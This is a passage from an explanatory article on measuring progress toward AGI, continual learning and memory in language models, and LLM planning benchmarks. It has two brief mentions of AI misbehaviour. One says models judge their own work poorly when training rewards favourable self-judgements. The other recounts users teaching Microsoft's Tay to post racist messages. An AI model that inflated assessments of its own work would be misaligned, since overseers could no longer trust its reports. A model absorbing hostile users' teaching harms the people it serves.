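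Newer models do have scores on a different scale, an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 126.2, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.5. The index shows that models kept improving after GPT-5, but it cannot measure the distance to AGI because no value on it represents AGI.

### How much depends on the weights?

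If reading and writing counted for half of general intelligence and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 76%. It has full marks in reading and writing, which adds 50 percentage points. Its other nine scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They average about 52, and half of that adds the other 26 points.

If memory storage counted for half of the total instead, GPT-5 would score about 32%, because it scores zero on storage and averages about 63 on the other nine abilities. The model and its test results are the same in both cases, so the distance to AGI depends on a choice of weights that the data don't determine.

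GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do change the scores considerably. GPT-4 gets about 42% if reading and writing make up half the total weight, but 15% if memory storage does. The scores are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 was closer to AGI than GPT-4, but poor evidence of how far away it was. Extending the trend from GPT-4's 27% to GPT-5's 57% to predict when scores will reach 100% also relies on the choice of weights.

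Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. They gave reasoning only 10%, even though reasoning tests strongly predict people's performance on other mental tests, and they point out that this correlation need not hold for AI. They also say that other weightings could be reasonable.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, replies that equal weighting is itself a strong claim about how much each ability matters. The score also depends on how finely one divides the list. Some versions of the psychological theory treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done that and given the resulting nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

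Reynolds suggests starting from human data and giving more weight to the abilities most closely tied to g. His example gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. On those weights GPT-5 scores about 64%. This result is awkward for Reynolds, whose main complaint is that equal weighting overrates a system that cannot retain anything. His example gives memory storage only 7%, less than it gets under equal weighting. He calls the numbers illustrative and would revise them once researchers have experimented on AI systems, for example by impairing one ability and seeing which others suffer.

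The small weights inside each ability are just as open to dispute. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, while transcribing speech is worth four. On paper, a system that could not plan could reach 99%. Abilities overlap, as Hendrycks and colleagues stress, so such a system would probably lose points elsewhere, perhaps on essays or hard mathematics. GPT-5 already has the planning point, but the tests for it involve arranging trips and meetings and stacking blocks, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can run a project for a month.

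### A measure that punishes weak spots

A more basic problem with adding up points is that, whatever the weights, strength in one ability can always make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this, describing a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage and would therefore have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its worst part, which, taken literally, is an argument against adding the scores.

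Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes it fairly literally. He replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean. If s₁ to s₁₀ are a model's scores in the ten abilities, each from 0 to 100, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For two scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18.

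A zero lowers a geometric mean much more than a 10 does, because the scores are multiplied together and a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5's nine other scores have a geometric mean of about 58, but including its zero for memory storage makes the mean zero. GPT-4 has four zeros, so its mean is also zero. Fourati's table nevertheless gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, because his calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula defined when p is negative. His text describes this mean as near zero.

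Fourati averages the result over every value of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single one. This gives totals of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure, which makes little difference.) He considers even 24% generous, because each ability's score is itself an average that hides gaps. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adapting when the rules of a card game change without warning. The unweighted geometric mean of the five reasoning scores is about 5%.

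Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract puzzle test on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because designers can make a test as hard as they like, so there is no reason to expect percentages on different scales to match.

The measure is also very sensitive near zero. If GPT-5 had passed a single one-point memory task, its ordinary total would have risen from 57 to 58, but its geometric mean would have jumped from zero to about 49. Fourati simulates a larger improvement, in which memory storage rises from 0 to 30% and nothing else changes. On the published scores, that would raise the ordinary total by three points and Fourati's score from 24% to about 54%. He considers this a strength, since fixing the worst weakness ought to help most. But about 40% of the apparent distance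 to AGI could then depend on how strictly a grader marks a few memory tests.

It also matters whether the other abilities depend on the weak one. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would get 90% from Hendrycks and colleagues and a little under 40% from Fourati. The lower score seems fair if the missing ability is memory storage. But a person who could neither hear nor speak, and who had full marks in everything else, would get the same score, and nobody would say that this person was less than halfway to general intelligence. Every gap is crippling under Fourati's formula, while other strengths can make up for any gap in an ordinary average. Neither formula includes evidence about how the abilities depend on one another, which is needed to decide which gaps are crippling.

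Reynolds also objects to the scores themselves, and no formula for combining them can meet this objection. Testers usually measure an ability once. If a model scored 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the published figure would be 70%. He proposes retesting after delays and under changed conditions, and reporting separately whether the system's pattern of strengths persists, whether it still knows what it learned, and whether it corrects its own mistakes.

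### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists identified the broad abilities by studying how people differ. A language model develops differently from a person, so its strengths and weaknesses may not fall into the same groups.

Krakauer looked for such divisions by treating 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking a battery of tests. Only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. For those 19, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, much more than it does in people. Part of the reason is that newer models are better at everything. When he compared models from the same period on four benchmarks, the single factor's share was 92% for releases between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for releases after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A second factor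 seemed to be emerging that separated searching for a solution from recalling learned information.

The last group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. His benchmarks also left out memory storage, vision and hearing, so the study is not a test of the ten abilities. But it does suggest that the structure of machine ability can change within a couple of years when developers change their training methods. A list based on studies of people cannot reflect such changes.

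Human abilities are the right things to check because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to define human-level AI. A list borrowed from psychology is also hard to rig. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that researchers cannot quietly narrow the list after seeing the results, and that a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable selection of tasks. The review also distinguishes the psychological theory behind the list, which predates the argument about AGI, from later choices, such as how to adapt and weight the tests. A century of evidence about people supports the theory but not those later choices.

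Switching off tools is one of those choices, and *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid web search in many tests because they regard it as a workaround that hides a weak memory. Yet they let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, which the post describes as using a strength in writing to cover a weakness in logic. The post also gives the hypothetical example of an AI with four parts that are each stupid alone but together are as intelligent as a person. This AI would fail if testers examined only one part at a time. The ban has a practical reason, since a history quiz with web access mainly tests searching, but it assumes that the thing to be scored is the model without its scaffold.

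### Google DeepMind's scheme has no total

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind published a rival scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten abilities, but only some are the same. The ten are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

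The differences would greatly affect how a chatbot is scored. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. In the DeepMind list, knowledge is part of memory, reading belongs to perception, writing belongs to generation, and mathematics has no heading of its own. Speed is not one of the ten headings, although DeepMind wants testers to report it separately. Planning, worth one point in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, is one of three named parts of executive functions in the DeepMind list.

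Burnell and colleagues say that earlier schemes lack robust comparisons with people, and they propose a stricter procedure. Testers would give an AI system a range of private tasks for each ability, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats in each ability, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

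Burnell and colleagues do not weight the ten results or add them together. They say a system below the human median in even one ability has a significant weakness, and one above the median in all ten can match at least half of the people in the sample in every ability. This rule depends only on the lowest result, as Fourati's formula does at its strictest. The question of how much one gap matters therefore remains even without a total. They acknowledge that researchers still need to show how weaknesses in each ability affect real work.

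The scheme is still a plan. The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and many of the tests did not exist when it was published. The public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the biggest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

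The DeepMind group also disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. It would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give human participants the same tools where the AI is expected to use them. The group admits that a difficulty with this approach is that a system's measured intelligence would depend partly on its scaffold. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would put it below the human median and so rule it out under the DeepMind rule as well, unless the testers counted notes saved by the scaffold as part of the system's memory.

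## Why do chatbots not learn from experience, and what would fix it?

A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it can draw on an earlier conversation only if it gets the information by some other method. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on tests that blocked these other methods. Researchers disagree about whether using such methods counts as learning.

### Four kinds of memory

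Within a single conversation, a chatbot relies on its context window. In the standard design, a mechanism called attention compares each new token with every earlier one and gives the most weight to those that seem relevant. If a user mentions that a client, Ms Ortiz, only takes calls after lunch, the model can use that fact a hundred pages later. It can also learn simple skills this way. Given three words in a made-up code and their translations, a good model can often decode a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it can work from a single example.

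Long context windows take a lot of computation, though. Reading 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons between pairs of tokens, and reading a million takes about 500 billion. Some newer designs reduce this work by skipping many of the comparisons. In any design, the contents of the window disappear when the conversation ends unless other software saves them.

Retrieval uses a store of documents or old conversations outside the model. Typically, software cuts the text into passages and uses a small neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts each question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and pastes them into the context window. The store can be far larger than any window, and people can easily correct it. But the model receives only the passages the search finds.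 A request to "book the client for 9 a.m. on Tuesday" contains neither Ms Ortiz's name nor the word "lunch", so the search may miss the old email about her preferences, and nothing in the window will show that it is missing.

A model can also write notes for later sessions. The scaffold gives it a file to write in and puts the file's contents back into the window at the start of the next session. Compaction is similar but happens within a long session. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from that. A note such as "Ortiz: afternoons only" is more useful than the email it came from, because the model has already worked out what matters. But the model has to guess what it will need, and anything it leaves out is lost unless the scaffold has kept the original.

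Of these methods, only changing the weights alters the model itself. Developers do this when they fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on new material. The model can then use what it learned without searching for it or taking up room in the context window. Weights can also hold skills that nobody knows how to put into words. However, fine-tuning usually needs many examples to teach what one sentence in the context window could convey, and it can make the model worse at things it already does well.

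### Catastrophic forgetting

The damage happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Imagine a network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, that says whether an animal can fly:

answer = w₁ × bird + w₂ × penguin

"Bird" is 1 if the animal is a bird and 0 if not, and "penguin" works the same way. An answer of 1 means that the animal flies, and 0 means that it doesn't. Suppose that training on robins has left w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 0. The network's answer is then correctly 1 for a robin, but it is also 1 for a penguin, which is wrong.

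Now the developer trains the network on penguins alone. Its answer for a penguin is 1 too high. Both weights count equally towards that answer, so the training program lowers both by the same amount, until w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is −0.5. The answer for a penguin is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct. But the same change lowers the answer for a robin from 1 to 0.5, halfway between yes and no, so the network has partly lost what it learned about robins.

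Two weights are enough to store both facts, since 1 and −1 would give the right answer for both birds. The training program missed that solution because it was given only penguins, and those examples don't show that lowering w₁ makes the answer for robins worse. If the developer alternates between robins and penguins, each robin raises w₁ again, and the weights gradually approach 1 and −1.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989. They trained a small network on sums involving the number one and then on sums involving two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the first set. In a language model, the same weights contribute to grammar, history and programming, so training on a company's invoices could make the model worse at any of these.

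Developers routinely mix old material with the new, as with the robins, and it helps a good deal. But the old material for a large model runs to trillions of tokens, so they can repeat only a sample, and they have to test the whole model again afterwards. Letting a model learn directly from the public would also be risky. Millions of people share one set of weights, so one customer's secrets might turn up in another's answers, and hostile users could teach the model whatever they liked. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and in 2016 users got it to post racist messages. The company withdrew it within a day. A separate copy of the model for each user would avoid both problems but would be enormously expensive.

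### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after a model has been put to use) was the main thing keeping language models from doing human-like work. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to make them useful in producing the podcast, by having them tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. Patel rated them 5 out of 10 at these jobs, which language models ought to be good at because they are short and involve only text. A new human editor might do no better at first but would improve by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, while the model would be no better after six months.

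Patel doubted that users could replace practice by writing a language model better instructions. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In Patel's analogy for teaching a language model, a student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become.

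Patel acknowledged that models do learn during a session. When he and a model drafted an essay together, its first four paragraphs would be bad, but its suggestions improved after he rewrote them. That progress was lost when the session ended. Compaction, which summarizes a session, preserved only some of what the model had learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had struggled to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

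Patel therefore concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, however many separate tasks the models could do. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032, but by November 2026 expected much faster progress. Patel also argued that solving the problem would have huge effects, because copies of one model could work in every profession and pool what they learned. A model that learned as well as a person might then soon know far more than any person.

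### Would better notes be enough?

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) replied that if four rewritten paragraphs are enough to give a model the right style, Patel could save a collection of them and load it at the start of every session. He suggested protecting improvements to code, like the one that was lost, with comments, which programmers already use to tell their successors why an odd-looking line is there. He wasn't certain this would work with Claude Code, but thought it should.

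Mowshowitz also thought that the saxophone analogy underrated the written notes. A model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, look up millions more and write programs to do what it cannot do directly. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary. Training human employees takes a lot of time and money too. American doctors need four years of medical school and four of residency after college, and employees in many jobs take years to repay what the employer spends on them. Hardly anybody had put comparable effort into preparing a language model for a particular job.

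Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, was more dismissive in a reply on Interconnects, calling Patel's version of continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In his view, language models will never learn continually the way people do, just as airliners do not fly the way birds do, but the overall system will still learn. He expected this to come from longer contexts, better retrieval and more computing power. He estimated that his entire blog came to 500,000 tokens, which would already fit into some models' context windows, though he said he had never tried this. He predicted better context management in 2026 and something that "feels like rapid adaptation" in 2027.

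Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended fine-tuning in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning does much the same. In his view, models do this less well because they judge their own work poorly, especially when training rewards them for favourable judgements, and because they learn less from each attempt. He saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix Patel's transcripts, but that no company had yet turned this into an easy product.

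He also questioned whether learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. The programming agents of mid-2025 did worse than people who had three hours to do a task, which is too little time to learn much on the job. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected a crude version of continual learning to come first, in which developers would fine-tune their models on the latest working experience every week and eventually every day. He gave a 50% chance of full continual learning by the end of 2028.

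Hendrycks and colleagues object to the kind of remedy Mowshowitz and Lambert propose. Their October 2025 paper describes long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses. They argue that using a huge context window in place of long-term memory is expensive, strains the model's attention and will not work for jobs that take weeks. In their view, retrieval hides two separate failings: models cannot reliably recall what is already in their weights, and they have no lasting, updatable memory of their own experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a small module added to the network, with the module's weights continually updated.

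The claim that notes hide a gap is reasonable if the gap still shows on some tasks. Playing the saxophone is a persuasive example, because reading about breath control does not give anyone the skill. A forgetful accountant with excellent files, however, may do the job as well as anyone. So the dispute depends partly on how much of a job people can write down, and partly on how well models use those notes.

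### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026. Players get a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). They aren't told what the objects are, what the actions do or what the goal is, so they have to try things, see what changes, guess the rules and plan accordingly. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

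ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted their actions. The benchmark for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, and a model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the benchmark. An average person would score below 100%, because many people take more actions than the median or fail to finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

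According to The Decoder, every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, which is still strangely low for a model that had finished Pokémon FireRed.

OpenAI found that the standard scaffold was discarding Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model's context still included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI built a scaffold that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

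The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard scaffold as the fairer one, but in September ARC Prize began publishing results from two scaffolds. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The second, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI's scaffold had done. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that score to the Provider Adapter and gives the model's score on the standard scaffold as 70.3%.

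| Model (2026) | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The weights in each row are the same for both scores, so the difference comes from better use of the context. ARC Prize also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before acting. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, including the one with no private reasoning. The adapter lets Astra keep its conclusions instead of working them out again. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the adapter runs took little more than a quarter of the time and about half the tokens of the standard runs.

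Other researchers have improved scores with different kinds of outside memory. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold, Schema, that makes a model write the rules of each game as a computer program. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model uses the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 95% on the public games with Schema. This figure is not comparable with those in the table, because Schema ran some games twice and kept the better score, and its designers could study the public games in advance. But Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games with the standard scaffold, and its weights had not changed.

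*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran a freely available model on a single graphics card with no internet connection. Each agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which survived when its context window filled up. The system scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Faisal reports that the first prize for papers went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose system keeps a complete record of what a model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code, so there is no need to guess in advance what will matter.

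These results support Lambert and Mowshowitz on an important point, because they show that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of something new and act on them more efficiently than most people if it can keep track of what it has found out. But the games' fixed, exact rules suit this kind of memory unusually well. GPT-6 Astra could record a player's position and direction in a line of shorthand, and Schema could write a whole game as a program. An editor's sense of which joke to cut is much harder to write down. Each game is also a single, fairly short project, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model would be better at a job after six months.

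Good memory does not make every model a good learner, either. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a separate, partly secret set a few weeks later. A model's ability to learn from its context window depends on its weights, and developers improved that ability by training a new model.

### Remembering between sessions

Chatbots in everyday use have had some memory across conversations for several years. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a list of saved facts about the user in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on past conversations as well. Anthropic later added similar features to Claude. If a user has mentioned a daughter's nut allergy, the chatbot may take it into account when suggesting recipes, because software puts text about the allergy, or about earlier chats, into the context window.

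In late 2024 Di Wu and colleagues tested chatbots' memory with LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Some questions are about a single detail. Others require the assistant to combine several conversations, work out when something happened, or notice that a later statement has replaced an earlier one, as when the user moves to another city. In one comparison, GPT-4o answered about 92% of questions correctly when given the whole chat history, while ChatGPT, using the same model and its own memory feature, answered about 58% correctly. The model could understand the conversations, but the memory feature often failed to save or find the right parts of them. Both the model and the memory feature are now old, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about today's products.

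Recalling a fact is also easier than learning from experience. MemoryArena, a benchmark published in February 2026, gives agents a series of connected tasks in separate sessions, and what an agent learns in one session affects what it should do in the next. It might have to plan a trip around preferences that came up earlier, or prove a result that depends on previous ones. Agents with near-perfect scores on an older test of recall from long conversations did poorly on MemoryArena.

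An agent can fail to learn from experience even with a perfect archive. Suppose an agent booking travel discovers that one airline's website charges twice if the user presses the back button. The lesson helps only if the agent records it as a general warning, finds it again when booking a different flight and acts on it. A person who had been charged twice would remember without having to search. This is the strongest reason to think that Hendrycks and colleagues are right about what the outside stores conceal, although an agent that took better notes might close much of the gap, as the programs that play ARC-AGI-3 have done within a single game.

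### Putting the learning into the weights

Adapters are the most practical way to change a model for one user or one job. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large square tables of weights. If W is one of these tables and x is the list of numbers entering it, the model normally computes Wx. With LoRA it computes

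Wx + BAx

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. In GPT-3, W could have 12,288 rows and as many columns, or about 151 million weights. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they contain only 98,304 weights between them. A company can therefore store many adapters and switch between them while using one copy of the main model. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, so any forgetting is reversible.

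Keeping the change small can limit how much a model learns. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on programming and mathematics usually learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but kept more of their other abilities. An adapter may be big enough to hold Patel's taste in transcripts, which is what Mowshowitz and Greenblatt had in mind, but too small to hold the skills of a new profession.

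Another difficulty is deciding what to train on. In June 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model on short encyclopaedia passages, then asked it questions with the passages hidden. It got about 33% right before the training and barely improved after training on the passages as written. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write its own study material, such as lists of what each passage implied, and training on this material raised its score to 47%. When it studied one passage after another, however, its memory of the earlier ones got worse, so catastrophic forgetting remained a problem even with adapters. By comparison, a chatbot with such a passage in its context window can usually answer questions about it straight away.

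Another approach is to train the model while it works on a problem. In November 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied this to the original ARC puzzles, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks how one grid in each pair becomes the other. For each new puzzle, their program made extra practice examples by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours. It then trained a temporary adapter on these examples before attempting the answer. A fairly small model reached 53%, as much as six times the score of the same kind of model without this step. The program discarded the adapter after each puzzle, so what the model learned from one puzzle could neither harm nor help its performance on the next.

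Some researchers would redesign the network so that lasting learning is part of its normal operation. In November 2025 Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed "nested learning", in which some parts of a network adjust every few tokens to absorb new information, while others change rarely and preserve older knowledge. Their test model, Hope, had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. It averaged about 57% on a group of language and common-sense tests, against about 52% for a standard network of similar size. Those scores show that such a design can work as a language model. It is much harder to establish whether a version the size of a commercial model could keep learning a job for months.

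A network that learns for a long time can also lose its ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy reached 89% early in the series but fell to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a much simpler kind of network. Many of its units had stopped responding to anything or duplicated one another, which left few that could adapt to a new task.

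Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a very small share of the network's units. The program estimates how much each unit contributes to the network's output, then gives new random incoming weights to those that contribute least. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the replacements don't disturb what the network already does, and protects them from removal until they have had time to become useful. With this change, the network kept learning new tasks well throughout the series. The researchers scored it only on its current task, so the experiment doesn't show whether it remembered the earlier ones. The networks in these experiments were also far smaller than a modern language model.

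### What people were using by late 2026

In December 2026, chatbots in general use still adapted to their users mainly through stored text. ChatGPT and Claude kept memories of past conversations, and programming agents such as Codex and Claude Code used notes and compaction to continue long jobs. Businesses could also buy models fine-tuned on their own material, but these models normally stop changing when the fine-tuning ends. Lambert's forecast that context management would improve in 2026 has therefore held up well, at least for programming and puzzle games.

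A few products come closer to Kokotajlo's picture of constant retraining. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, described how they updated the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They recorded which suggestions people accepted, used that as the reward for reinforcement learning and released new weights several times a day. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor could do this because it handled more than 400 million requests a day and got immediate feedback from every accepted or rejected suggestion. All its users shared the same model, so it learned what programmers in general tend to accept. Patel's human editors learned what one person wanted, from far fewer examples and without anyone scoring each one.

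## Can language models plan?

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues give it one point out of a hundred, but almost any job that takes more than a few minutes depends on it. Researchers have long studied planning with small artificial problems, the best known being stacking blocks.

### A problem with four blocks

A red block sits on a blue block, and a yellow block sits on an orange block. The blue and orange blocks are on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one, using a hand that can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

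It is easiest to work backwards. The last action must be to stack orange on red, so the hand has to be holding orange. The hand can pick up orange only if the hand is empty and orange is clear, but yellow is in the way. That gives a plan of four actions:

1. Lift yellow off orange.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

The shortest plan takes four actions, two to clear the orange block and two to move it. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) include GPT-4's answer to this problem in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests that they later extended to that model. GPT-4 used six actions because it also moved the red block from the blue block to the table. The extra actions were unnecessary but broke no rule, so the plan counted as a success.

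Four blocks can be arranged in stacks in 73 ways, and ten blocks in about 59 million, so a planner that searches blindly soon has too many arrangements to check. But putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up always works, and takes at most four actions per block. A planner that keeps track of where everything is can therefore easily find a plan for any number of blocks, though finding the shortest plan can be extremely hard.

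These problems are set in a closed world, where the rules are complete, nothing moves unless the planner moves it, and a program can check the answer. A builder renovating a house has no list of permitted actions and may have to deal with damp plaster, an electrician who cancels, and owners who change their minds about the kitchen. Making the first plan is a small part of the work, and most of the difficulty is in noticing that the plan has gone wrong and changing it. A model could be excellent at stacking blocks and still be hopeless at planning renovations, so performance on one is weak evidence of performance on the other.

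### Disguised puzzles

PlanBench came from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who had studied planning for decades and doubted that language models could plan. Earlier claims that they could were based mostly on everyday tasks. If a model produces a good plan for a birthday party, it may have worked out the plan itself or reproduced one of the thousands on the internet.

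The group therefore made disguised versions of its puzzles. In one, the actions "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack" became "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". Another version used random strings of letters and numbers. The logic is identical, so a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of names, solves the disguised puzzle just as it solves the original. A model that relies on training text about blocks should do much worse.

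GPT-4 solved about 34% of the 600 ordinary block problems, about 4% of those with misleading names and about 2% of those with random names. An earlier OpenAI model solved about 7% of the ordinary ones. The problems had at most five blocks. The group also gave ordinary block problems to 50 people, and 39 found a valid plan.

GPT-4's lower success rate on the disguised problems is good evidence that it relied on familiar words. It is weaker evidence that the model could not plan at all, since people would also find it harder to keep track of objects when the actions have unrelated names such as "feast". The model's 34% success rate on the undisguised problems already suggested that it planned poorly.

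OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and Kambhampati's group tested it within days. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of those with misleading names, on which no earlier language model had reached 5%. On longer problems, with six to twenty blocks, its score fell to about 24%. When given block problems with no solution, it identified 27% as impossible and produced full, necessarily wrong plans for 54%. o1-preview was much better at planning than earlier language models, but it was still expensive and unreliable. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all the ordinary problems in about a quarter of a second each.

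### An external checker

In early 2024, before reasoning models appeared, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a way to get sound plans despite language models being unreliable planners. They thought the models were good at suggesting ideas but bad at verifying them, so they suggested leaving verification to other software.

In this scheme the model proposes a complete plan, and a checking program simulates it one action at a time. If an action breaks a rule, the program reports the problem, for example that the hand cannot pick up the orange block because the yellow one is on it. Software adds this error message to the model's context window, and the model tries again until a plan passes or it reaches a limit on attempts. Other checkers can assess a plan's cost or style. Any plan that passes is certain to obey the rules the checker was given, but the process may not produce one.

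With up to 15 rounds of this feedback, GPT-4's score rose to 82% on ordinary block problems but reached only about 10% on the disguised ones. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99% of the problems (1 − 0.66¹⁵). Even a 4% chance per attempt would solve nearly half. The actual scores were far lower, so GPT-4, which still had to come up with each plan itself, must have kept failing on the same problems even after the program pointed out its errors.

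In a related test on 100 block problems, GPT-4 solved 55 when it checked its own plans and 88 when a separate program checked them.

The proposal's main limitation is that someone has to write the checker's rules. That is easy for blocks and practical for flight bookings or factory schedules, but nobody can do it for a house renovation. Kambhampati's group suggested that models could help draft the rules and people could correct them, which shifts some of the work without eliminating it.

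### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

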